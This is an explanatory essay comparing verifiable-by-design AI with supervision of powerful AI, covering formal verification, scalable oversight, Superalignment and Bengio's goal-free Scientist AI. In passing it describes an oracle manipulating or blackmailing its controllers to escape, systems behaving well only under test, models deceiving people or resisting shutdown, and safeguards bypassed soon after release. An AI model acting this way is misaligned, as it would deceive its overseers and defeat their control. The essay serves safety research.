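# Restricting AI systems to what can be verified, or building supervisors for powerful ones

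## What it means to limit an AI system or to supervise it

Researchers have proposed two broad ways to make a highly capable AI system safe. Developers could build only systems limited enough to be proven safe before use. Or they could build powerful systems and have strong supervisors (people, other AI systems or both) judge the work from outside. However, a limited system may be unable to do the job, and a supervisor may not notice when a powerful system gets it wrong.

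Both proposals address the problem that people have to rely on work they cannot check themselves. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to write the software that sets the dose on its infusion pumps. The nurses cannot read the code. A programmer may not have time to read all of it, and if the system is better at programming than she is, she may mistake a faulty line for a correct one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that writes a billion lines of complicated code. Reading them at one line a second, without sleep, would take almost 32 years.

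According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), by late 2026 AI agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals, already act faster and in greater volume than the people legally responsible for them can oversee, and the strain is worst where a few people answer for many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), also from that autumn, deals with AI systems that write the code and run the experiments for AI research.

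### Inputs, proofs and guarantees

Some machines are simple enough to check completely. For example, a thermostat whose sensor reports the temperature as an 8-bit number has 2^8 = 256 possible readings. If the thermostat uses only the current reading to decide whether to switch the heating on, an engineer can try all 256 and compare each result with the requirement.

A language model takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Say the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the prompt is 1,000 tokens long, a page or two of text. Each position can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so the number of possible prompts is

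(10^5)^1000 = 10^5000.

A machine that had tried a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36 by now. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but they can't simply be ignored, because an attacker can type gibberish. Complete checking can be impractical even for systems much simpler than a language model. A thermostat that bases its decision on the last ten readings, each with 256 possible values, has 256^10 possible histories, or about 10^24. Checking a billion of them a second would take about 38 million years.

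A proof, though, can cover cases that nobody has tried. For example, we can prove that adding any whole number to itself gives an even number, without trying every number. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to machines. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and then proves mathematically that the system meets it on every input the proof covers. If a few lines of ordinary code cut off each of a language model's replies after 500 characters, a programmer can prove that no reply will be longer, whatever the prompt. She cannot prove in the same way that no reply will do harm, because she has no precise statement of harm and the content of a reply depends on billions of learned numbers with little structure she can reason from.

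How far a proof reaches therefore depends on the design. A model class is the set of all systems that a given design can produce, such as all neural networks of one architecture and size. Its expressiveness is how wide a range of functions or programs it can represent. The thermostat again makes a usable example:

- A design with a single dial switches the heating on whenever the reading is below the dial's setting. With settings from 0 to 256, the design can produce 257 different thermostats.
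- A design with a free on-or-off entry for each reading can produce 2^256 thermostats, about 10^77.

If the heating must stay off at every reading of 200 or more, the engineer has to check 56 entries in the table of free entries. With the dial she checks only the reading of 200, because a dial thermostat that is off at 200 is off at everything above it. But a reading of 0 probably means a broken sensor, and the dial, unlike the table, can't switch the heating off at 0 while leaving it on at 1. A restriction is a limit that someone builds into a system so that its safety can be proved or argued for in advance. The dial's restriction made the proof easier but ruled out a useful safety feature. Turing-complete designs, which can run any program given unlimited time and memory, are at the far end of the scale.

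A successful proof yields a guarantee, an exact or probabilistic statement that holds under stated assumptions. Its value depends heavily on those assumptions. If the sensor sticks at 100, the heating may run all night and still meet the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a guarantee relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The specification can also be the wrong one. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, distinguishes verification, which is checking that a system was built correctly, from validation, which is checking that it was the right system to build.

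Tests give weaker evidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (At the usual 95% confidence, the bound is looser, about three in a million.) This estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may take more risks around such cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during the test, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal this.

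The argument for theory over trial and error rests partly on the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good case for understanding what one builds, but a weaker one for formal proof in particular, since bridge engineers still use load tests and safety margins.

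### Supervision that scales

Scalable oversight refers to methods of judging and training systems whose work the overseer could not reliably check unaided. The definition has shifted. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recounts, Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

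The overseer described in 2016 lacked time, while the one described in 2022 lacked ability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats both as current problems for AI agents, which may act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's expertise. The obvious remedy for a lack of time is assistants that read quickly and that the overseer has reason to trust. A lack of ability is harder to remedy, because the overseer must get a correct verdict out of systems that know more than she does. In one proposal, debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim before a human judge. Most such work relies on the observation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a completed crossword, for example, is easier than solving it.

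One objection to using AI to supervise other AI is that the monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes this point and adds that finding a problem does not prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers could use supervision techniques to push capabilities past the point where people can reliably monitor them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

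### Where "superalignment" comes from

The best-known attempt to make supervision scale began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment, a name that became a term in the field. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, and OpenAI said it had no solution. The company's main technique at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and people would not be able to judge the outputs of a system much smarter than themselves.

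OpenAI's plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work and align stronger systems step by step. To align that researcher, the team would need a training method in which AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and an understanding of how models generalise human oversight to tasks that nobody can supervise. The team would also search automatically for problematic behaviour and internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI's standard was that a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. The plan did not call for a limited system or a formal proof.

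OpenAI gave the programme four years, until July 2027, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 both leaders left, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company's account that the work would be more deeply integrated with its research teams.

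Half a dozen people familiar with the team all told *Fortune* that it had received nothing close to the promised share of computing power and that the leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One added that nobody had settled how to count the 20%, which might have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine, but Leike had said publicly that his team was at times "struggling for compute", so the shortage is well attested. Its cause is less clear, since five sources said that matters worsened after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and one said that the trouble went back to the start.

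In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one. The programme lost its leaders and lacked resources, so it is poor evidence of whether its approach could have worked.

The term "superalignment" remained in use after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, credits the term to OpenAI and uses it for the problem of keeping AI systems much more intelligent than humans aligned with human values and intentions. The survey names two approaches, both forms of supervision. One is scalable oversight. The other is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model is trained on the judgements of a weaker supervisor in the hope that it will outperform that supervisor. The survey does not list systems limited enough to verify, although they would also be an answer to the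 problem if they were capable enough to be useful.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an older, different distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), between capability control, which limits what a superintelligent system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, describes the main kinds of capability control. Boxing cuts the system off from the outside world as far as possible. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Stunting limits its abilities or its information. Tripwires are tests, run without its knowledge, that shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

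The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method* lists four methods from the book. Direct specification means writing down the goals or rules. Domesticity means giving the system modest aims. Indirect normativity means describing a procedure for the system to work out what to value. Augmentation means starting from a mind with acceptable motives and making it more capable.

Two years before the book, Bostrom had examined one kind of limited system with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Their paper *Thinking inside the box* concerns an "oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Those answers can have large effects even if the box confining the oracle is perfect and lets nothing else out, as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes for the sake of argument. A sufficiently skilled oracle might persuade, bribe or blackmail its controllers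 into giving it more control, or give answers whose distant effects lead to its release. Even without manipulation, an oracle has some influence outside the box whenever people use its answers. If the hospital had an oracle write its pump software, for example, that software would be running at the bedside.

A second objection to capability control is that it only buys time. *Superintelligence 13* raises the concern that someone less careful will build an unconstrained system that overtakes the boxed one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might be nearly as useful or might help bring about a more stable situation. Legal scholarship still distinguishes controlling a system from shaping its goals. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) divides the risks of superintelligence into control (whether people could contain or deactivate such a system) and alignment (whether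 its goals would stay consistent with human values).

Restricting a system so that it can be verified is narrower than capability control, because developers can stunt a system until it is weak and still have no argument that it is safe. Supervision can fall under both of Bostrom's categories, capability control and motivation selection. A supervisor limits what the system can do by blocking bad actions, and developers who train the system on the supervisor's verdicts also shape its goals.

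### Four places to secure safety

It is more useful to compare proposals by where each one secures safety. There are four such places, and the hospital's pump software could rely on any of them.

| Where safety is secured | What the hospital would do | What it would have to rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system can compute | Use a system that can produce only dosing rules of a simple, provable form | The proof and its assumptions |
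| Whether the system has goals | Use a system that predicts what a competent programmer would write and pursues no aim of its own | The absence of hidden or acquired goals |
| Which outputs get through | Let any system write the code, and install it only if a checker confirms a proof that the dose stays under the limit | The checker and the specification |
| Who judges the system | Have programmers with AI assistants review the code and reject what they find faulty | The skill and honesty of the judges |

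The checker in the third row determines whether an output may be used, without requiring trust in the system that produced it. It applies a fixed criterion, whereas a human or AI judge relies on an opinion of the work.

The line between designing a system and controlling it depends on what counts as "the system". *The Singapore Consensus* notes that an external filter can count as part of the system's design or as control over the system. The same is true of scaffolds, the ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and connects it to tools. A model that only predicts text may have no goals, but the model and its scaffold together work through a task as an agent would.

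Some proposals combine limits with supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the idea of using AI systems that are not agents to monitor the actions that agents propose and block them where necessary. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods that make an agent act cautiously with conformal techniques, which are statistical methods that use past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. The resulting oversight protocol has a formal guarantee while it runs, although nobody has proved anything about the inner workings of the agent it oversees.

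## The case for building only systems that can be verified

Some researchers want developers to build only AI systems that come with a proof of safety. A highly capable system might recognise a test or talk a supervisor into approving bad work, but it could not prove a false theorem, however intelligent it was. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the strongest version of this position in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only way to guarantee control of very powerful AI systems, and that anyone with another plan should explain in detail how it guarantees success.

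Supporters of restriction accept an old theorem in computer science that no general method can tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Although the theorem seems to make verification hopeless, they see it as a reason to stop inspecting finished systems and build new ones from parts that are already proven.

### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, T. T would read the code of any program and use H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. T would then loop forever if H predicted that the program would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. Given its own code, T would do the opposite of whatever H predicted,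 so H could not be right in every case.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs) that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. This includes "never does harm", but not properties of the code itself, such as its length.

To see why, suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever does harm. A programmer wants to know whether some program M stops on an input i. She writes a new program with two steps:

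1. Run M on i in a simulation, so that nothing M does has any effect outside.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program does harm if M stops, but if M runs forever, it never reaches step 2 and does no harm. Without running the new program, she can give it to the checker and learn from the verdict whether M stops. That would solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist. The proof for other properties differs only in step 2. If a program that runs forever without output has the property, step 2 imitates a program that lacks it. Otherwise, step 2 imitates a program that has it.

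*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to whether an AI system would harm people and whether people could contain it. No algorithm can answer either question correctly for every system. But this doesn't show that a particular system can't be contained, or even that nobody can prove it safe.

### Building from proven parts

The theorem is about a checker that must work on every possible program. "The keyword here is arbitrary", write Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Developers can avoid programs that are hard to check. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but a programmer who uses only loops like "repeat this 50 times" knows that her program will halt.

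Melo and colleagues assume a judge function, J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i and "false" if it isn't. They call a system aligned if J returns "true" for its output on every input. They propose building systems from a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

Whether a combination of verified systems is safe depends on the operation used to combine them. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump must never deliver more than 10 ml an hour, and two dosing rules provably respect this limit. A rule that takes the smaller of their two answers respects it too, and so does a rule that takes the average, but a rule that adds the answers could deliver 20 ml an hour. A designer who allows the first two operations and forbids addition can therefore keep combining rules indefinitely. Each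 new rule is safe because its parts were, so a few proofs at the start cover infinitely many systems.

Halting is the property that Melo and colleagues work through in detail. Most neural networks consist of additions, multiplications and simple functions applied to the results. Each of these operations finishes, so a network with a fixed number of layers finishes too. Recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, also finish as long as the designer fixes the number of rounds.

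If a system always halts and takes inputs of L bits, someone could run it on all 2^L inputs and apply J to each output, so whether the system is aligned is decidable. In practice, there are usually too many inputs to try, just as there are too many possible prompts to test on a language model. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a method that needs less computation for common kinds of network, which split their inputs into regions and behave like a linear formula within each one. An engineer could check each region instead of each input, although there may be a great many regions too.

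Every real computer has finite memory and so a finite number of states, which makes all such questions decidable in principle. But a single megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many to check in practice. Melo and colleagues want designs that reduce the number to around 2^80, the number of possible histories for the thermostat that uses its last ten readings. Checking them at a billion billion a second would take two weeks, so 2^80 is at best near the edge of what is feasible.

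Their more practical suggestion is to mask bad outputs. The system runs the model and applies J to the output. If J rejects it, the system substitutes a stock output that J accepts. For instance, if a network is supposed to give the probability that a picture shows a cat, a line of code can replace any number above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. Masking requires only that the model is sure to halt, however obscure its inner workings, so any other guarantee about the output has to come from J.

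Masking also takes extra computing time, and the stock output may be useless or even unsafe. If the pump is giving a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, switching to a dose of zero could kill her. Melo and colleagues assume that J accepts at least one output for every input, but the hospital would have to find those outputs.

The guarantee is also easy to lose. A language model produces one token after another until it produces a marker that ends the text, and it may never produce one. Developers therefore cut the model off after a fixed number of tokens. But if a scaffold calls the model again and again until its output marks the task as complete, the combined system may run forever, even though each call halts. Some methods for improving a model's reasoning make this harder to rule out, because they suppress the marker that ends the reasoning and insert the word "Wait" to keep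 the model going.

Even a loop that ends causes trouble, because J was defined for one output at a time. A judge function that accepts any single dose of up to 10 ml will accept a hundred such doses in a row.

Melo and colleagues would restore halting with a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function, a formula for what it should maximise, of the form

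U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is much the better idea. It stops the system whatever the system is trying to do, while the cost term only works if the system really does maximise U, which is the sort of thing the verification was meant to establish. Even a counter may not be enough for agents that write and run their own code, since, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, more autonomous systems can more easily escape their stopping conditions. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a finite, halting design makes the question decidable only for one fixed system, and not for whatever that system may later turn itself into.

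### Bounds that cover infinitely many inputs

Engineers can prove properties of a neural network without checking every input individually. One simple method is to calculate interval bounds. Engineers take the range of possible inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible result.

Take a tiny network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

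y = 3h + 1

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1. Then:

- 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1.
- h lies between 0 and 1, because max(0, …) replaces negative numbers with 0.
- y lies between 1 and 4.

If y is the pump's rate in millilitres an hour, three lines of arithmetic prove that the rate stays below 10 for infinitely many inputs. The bounds are also exact here, since x = 0 gives y = 1 and x = 1 gives y = 4.

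The method is less accurate when the same quantity appears twice. If x again lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But a calculation that handles the two terms separately subtracts one number between 0 and 1 from another, and gets a range of −1 to 1. This range is sound, meaning it contains every possible answer, but it is loose.

Loose bounds can make a safe system impossible to verify. Suppose a network that sets a pump's rate in ml an hour has two hidden units that both compute max(0, x), and its output is 100 times the first minus 100 times the second, which is always 0. If each unit's value ranges from 0 to 1, interval bounds put the output between −100 and 100, so an engineer who relied on them couldn't show that the pump stays below 10 ml an hour.

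She could get tighter bounds by cutting the input range into pieces and bounding the output on each one. With ten equal pieces, x varies by only 0.1 within each, and the bounds on the output shrink to between −10 and 10. But the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with 20 inputs, each cut into ten pieces, has 10^20 combinations to check. More sophisticated methods track how each quantity depends on the input, so that the two terms cancel, but they need more computation per step.

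The alternative is to choose a design for which the easily computed bounds are exact. Suppose every weight in the network (the learned numbers that multiply its inputs) must be zero or positive, and every hidden unit applies max(0, …) as above. Raising an input can then never lower the output. The output is lowest when every input is at its minimum and highest when every input is at its maximum, so an engineer can find both bounds by running the network twice. The dial thermostat was easy to verify for the same reason, and it had the same kind of drawback. This network can't represent a dose that should rise with a reading up to a point and then fall.

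### Turning learned skills into verified code

Nobody yet has a set of proven operations from which to build something as capable as a language model. Melo and colleagues leave applying their idea to language models for future work. Tegmark and Omohundro propose getting around this problem by using neural networks for the learning and then running something else in their place.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are good at learning because training can improve the weights in small steps, with a calculation at each step to determine how to change them. Someone searching through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training is over, though, the network is only one way of running the algorithm it has learned. They expect that ordinary software, which engineers know how to prove things about, could run the same algorithm with no loss of performance.

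Their plan divides the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. AI systems would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI help. An AI system could write the proof, but not the program that checks it.

This division makes sense because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one may take enormous effort. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has a checker written in 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People can read 300 lines carefully, and they would then not need to trust, or even understand, the system that wrote the proof.

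Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with systems whose specifications are easy to write. The requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials is simple to state formally, yet programmers keep finding security flaws in basic tools such as Secure Shell, which people use to log in to remote computers. Other early targets are blockchains, encrypted communication and critical infrastructure. These projects would be valuable even if nobody ever verified a more general AI system.

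The harder part is getting the code out of the network. An AI system could write down what it has learned, as a physicist does when she turns her sense of how objects fall into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a system able to do this for everything it has learned might already have to be as intelligent as a person, in which case the method would become available too late. Alternatively, a second AI system could examine the network from outside and extract the algorithm, an automated form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

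Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, built a small working version of this in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest recurrent network that can do a task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights and looks for clusters in the network's hidden states, the numbers the network carries from one step to the next. If the states fall into a few tight clusters, the network is in effect a machine with a few discrete states, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that describe how it moves between them. The result is a short Python program.

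For a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into just four clusters, which two bits can represent. The two bits were the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. MIPS had recovered the binary version of the addition method taught in school, without being given any human-written code.

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 simple tasks, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The failures matter more than this comparison, which dates from January 2024. MIPS could add in base 2 but not base 3, and could keep a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4. It also failed to find the largest number seen so far, or to tell whether a string of parentheses was balanced. In some cases the clusters were too noisy to read, and in others the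 network had stored information in continuous quantities that did not form clusters. The networks had learned all of these tasks perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues dropped any task on which training fell short.

The team also proved one of the extracted programs correct. They translated the binary adder by hand into Dafny, a language designed for verification, and added the statements that Dafny needed to complete the proof. The main text describes the result as covering any binary numbers, but the proof in the appendix is for numbers of exactly 10 bits. There are 2^20 pairs of these, about a million, which an ordinary laptop could test in moments. So the experiment shows that each step from trained network to verified code is possible for one very easy task, with people doing the last step.

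How far the chain could extend depends on whether large networks contain algorithms short enough to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that they do when they claim that performance wouldn't suffer. The *Singapore Consensus*, for which Tegmark was one of the writing coordinators, is more cautious. It lists distillation into verified code among the ways to guarantee safety by design, but also calls it a form of capability reduction, because a system may be able to turn only some of its knowledge into code. Its example is a physicist who can program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

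I find the example persuasive, but it concerns a person examining her own mind, and an outside system with access to every weight might do better. MIPS is some evidence that it can, on a very small scale. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that formal and quantitative verification can't yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

### Who writes the judge function?

Even if all this worked, developers might find that their system is unsafe. Melo and colleagues say that a halting design makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. They point out that masking could equally produce a provably misaligned system, by replacing good outputs with bad ones. Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that a negative result is useful, especially if it includes an input on which the system fails, because developers get it before anyone is hurt.

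Tegmark and Omohundro go further and treat the lack of a proof as a danger in itself. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof from that theory. Because computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful enough adversary may find out how. This is right in principle, but the shortest proof might be a list of cases too long for any computer to store. A system could then be safe without anyone being able to show it, so failing to find a proof is a reason for caution but only weak evidence of a flaw.

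A more serious difficulty is that the method assumes J already exists. Melo and colleagues treat defining it as a separate problem, and admit that this is the main difficulty in applying their method. J has to be a program that always finishes and gives the right verdict on every output, including outputs nobody has thought of. For a general-purpose assistant, that would mean defining harm in code.

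The proof would also depend on its world model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's doubt that provably safe general AI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. I think this is a minor worry for most purposes, as Newton's theory of gravity was still accurate enough for building bridges after Einstein replaced it. Ordinary mistakes, such as failing to model air in the pump's tube, are more likely to matter.

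The position is therefore strongest where people can say exactly what they want to rule out. A hospital can have it proved that an infusion pump never delivers more than 10 ml an hour, because that limit can be written as a line of code. The proof doesn't show that the pump gives the right dose, since a pump that delivers nothing would also pass. Whether 6 ml is right for a patient depends on her weight, her kidneys and what else she has taken.

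## The case for a predictor without goals

Judging whether 6 ml an hour is right for a particular patient takes broad medical knowledge, and nobody knows how to build that from a small set of proven operations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work on deep neural networks underlies today's AI models, instead proposes limiting what an AI's training rewards and what role it has. His "Scientist AI" could still learn as much as its developers can teach it and consider any hypothesis that a computer program can express. It would estimate the probability of statements such as "this dose will harm this patient", with no aim of its own for the patient, the hospital or itself.

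### Intelligence without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divided agency into three pillars: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (a system's means of acting on the world). They argued that agency is dangerous only when all three are present, so a designer could keep the intelligence and reduce the other two. In the non-technical overview *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treated each pillar as a matter of degree, so a design can reduce agency without removing it.

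Today's models may pick up goals in two ways. They first learn to continue text written by people, who have goals and sometimes lie to reach them. Developers then reward the answers that evaluators prefer, in effect rewarding a model for its influence on a person. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's answers. They hypothesise that implicit agency is the root cause of misalignment, and they can point to experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown.

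In an interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, Bengio compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while putting speed detectors along the highway. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. His alternative is a driver who also wants to reach the destination but behaves well because he believes God is watching and he can hide nothing.

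Bengio began this work in the spring of 2024, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). In March 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he had co-founded, and on 3 June he launched a nonprofit called LawZero. Its name comes from Isaac Asimov's zeroth law of robotics, which forbids robots from harming humanity. TIME reported at the launch that LawZero had raised nearly $30 million from philanthropic backers. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and no settled product, but Patriquin reports that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models.

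By January 2026, Bengio was convinced that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, though three years earlier he had been "desperate". Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) recounts this from an interview he gave to *Fortune*. He credited a new line of research rather than any single discovery, and LawZero published the mathematical case for it that July.

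### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary training text mixes measurements, opinions, jokes and lies without labelling them. LawZero would rewrite every source before training, in a step called epistemic contextualisation. It would present direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as "communication acts", which record that someone said something, with the source and date.

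A drug leaflet, for example, might become "The manufacturer stated in 2019 that this drug is safe at 6 ml an hour". That record is true even if the drug is dangerous. The claim that the drug is safe becomes a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability.

The model that makes these estimates is the Predictor, Q. Given some context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true. Training pushes Q towards a Bayesian posterior, which is what remains of a set of initial beliefs after an ideal reasoner has updated them on the evidence:

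P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior (the initial beliefs), and D_n is the dataset of n records. The prior covers causal models, which are programs describing how each fact about the world depends on others, and it gives shorter programs more weight.

Suppose the prior puts the chance that the drug is safe at 50%. Suppose also that a manufacturer would print the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. After reading the leaflet, the probability that the drug is safe is

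(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

A model trained to imitate leaflets would repeat that the drug is safe. The ideal reasoner raises its probability that the drug is safe only from 50% to 60%, because it also considers why a manufacturer might say so.

Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it depends only on the prior, the evidence and the kind of model, and never on the effects it might have. An honest answer can still be wrong. Calculating the exact posterior would also take far too much computation, so Q can only approximate it.

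Contextualisation is the least finished part of the design. Bengio and colleagues state what the process must achieve but give no completed algorithm. They accept that it may occasionally mislabel a source, and would respond with data-quality checks and more cautious predictions. But much of the argument depends on correct labels. If the process recorded the leaflet's claim as a fact, the Predictor would treat the claim as certain, even while working as designed.

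### Training that ignores consequences

Predictions can change what they predict. If a Predictor forecasts a drug shortage, hospitals may stockpile the drug and cause one. If developers then score the Predictor on whether its forecast came true, they reward it for a shortage it helped create. Over many rounds, such training could favour Predictors that make the world easier to predict.

LawZero's design forbids this kind of feedback. Training may penalise a Predictor for departing from the posterior, but may never reward or penalise it for the consequences of its answers. The ban also covers less obvious choices, such as keeping the saved version of the model that made the smallest errors after release. If a shortage follows, developers may record it in the dataset for a later training run, as they would any other event.

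The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. It treats releasing a forecast as an intervention in the world and estimates what would follow.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of this rule, which they call consequence-invariance. It requires training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of the future that leaves the past and the prior's probabilities unchanged.

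Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a whole number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast affects the odds. Swapping "up" and "down" throughout produces an equally likely future. If a Predictor respects this symmetry and its forecasts favour upward moves at 3, they must favour downward moves by the same amount at −3. It can't steer the number towards 5, because that would require favouring upward moves at both places. It could steer towards 0, since favouring downward moves at 3 and upward moves at −3 is symmetrical. The protection depends on which symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how far it extends. They also concede that the formal requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the simpler ban on feedback needs more study.

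### The Explainer and the guardrail

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question. For a question about the dose, it might propose "the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages its answer over several sets of statements. People can read the statements as a record of the reasoning.

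The Explainer also helps train the Predictor. Whenever a source claims x, the Explainer has to include "x is true" among the possible explanations, so the Predictor learns to judge facts even in fields where the data contain little except claims. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor learning facts over imitating claims, because one fact can explain many claims. If a drug damages the liver, that fact explains warnings in many languages, which a model that only imitates would have to learn separately.

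The scaffold, which is ordinary code, then decides what to release. It first looks for a forecast that will still be right once people have read it. Suppose that announcing a probability q of a shortage makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5q. Announcing 20% would make the true probability 30%, so that forecast would be wrong. Only a forecast of 40% stays correct, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Some situations have several such forecasts, as with a rumour that could cause a bank run or die out. The scaffold then has to choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm.

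Before releasing an answer, the scaffold applies a guardrail. Designers specify a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates the probability of H with and without the answer's release. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if release increases the estimated log-odds of H by at least a threshold α.

If α is 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, an increase of about 0.70 in log-odds. But it releases one that raises the chance from 50% to 60%, an increase of only 0.41. Designers could set α at 0.4 to withhold both answers, but the guardrail would then refuse more often. This approach also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. It wouldn't be for a patient who depends on the pump, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

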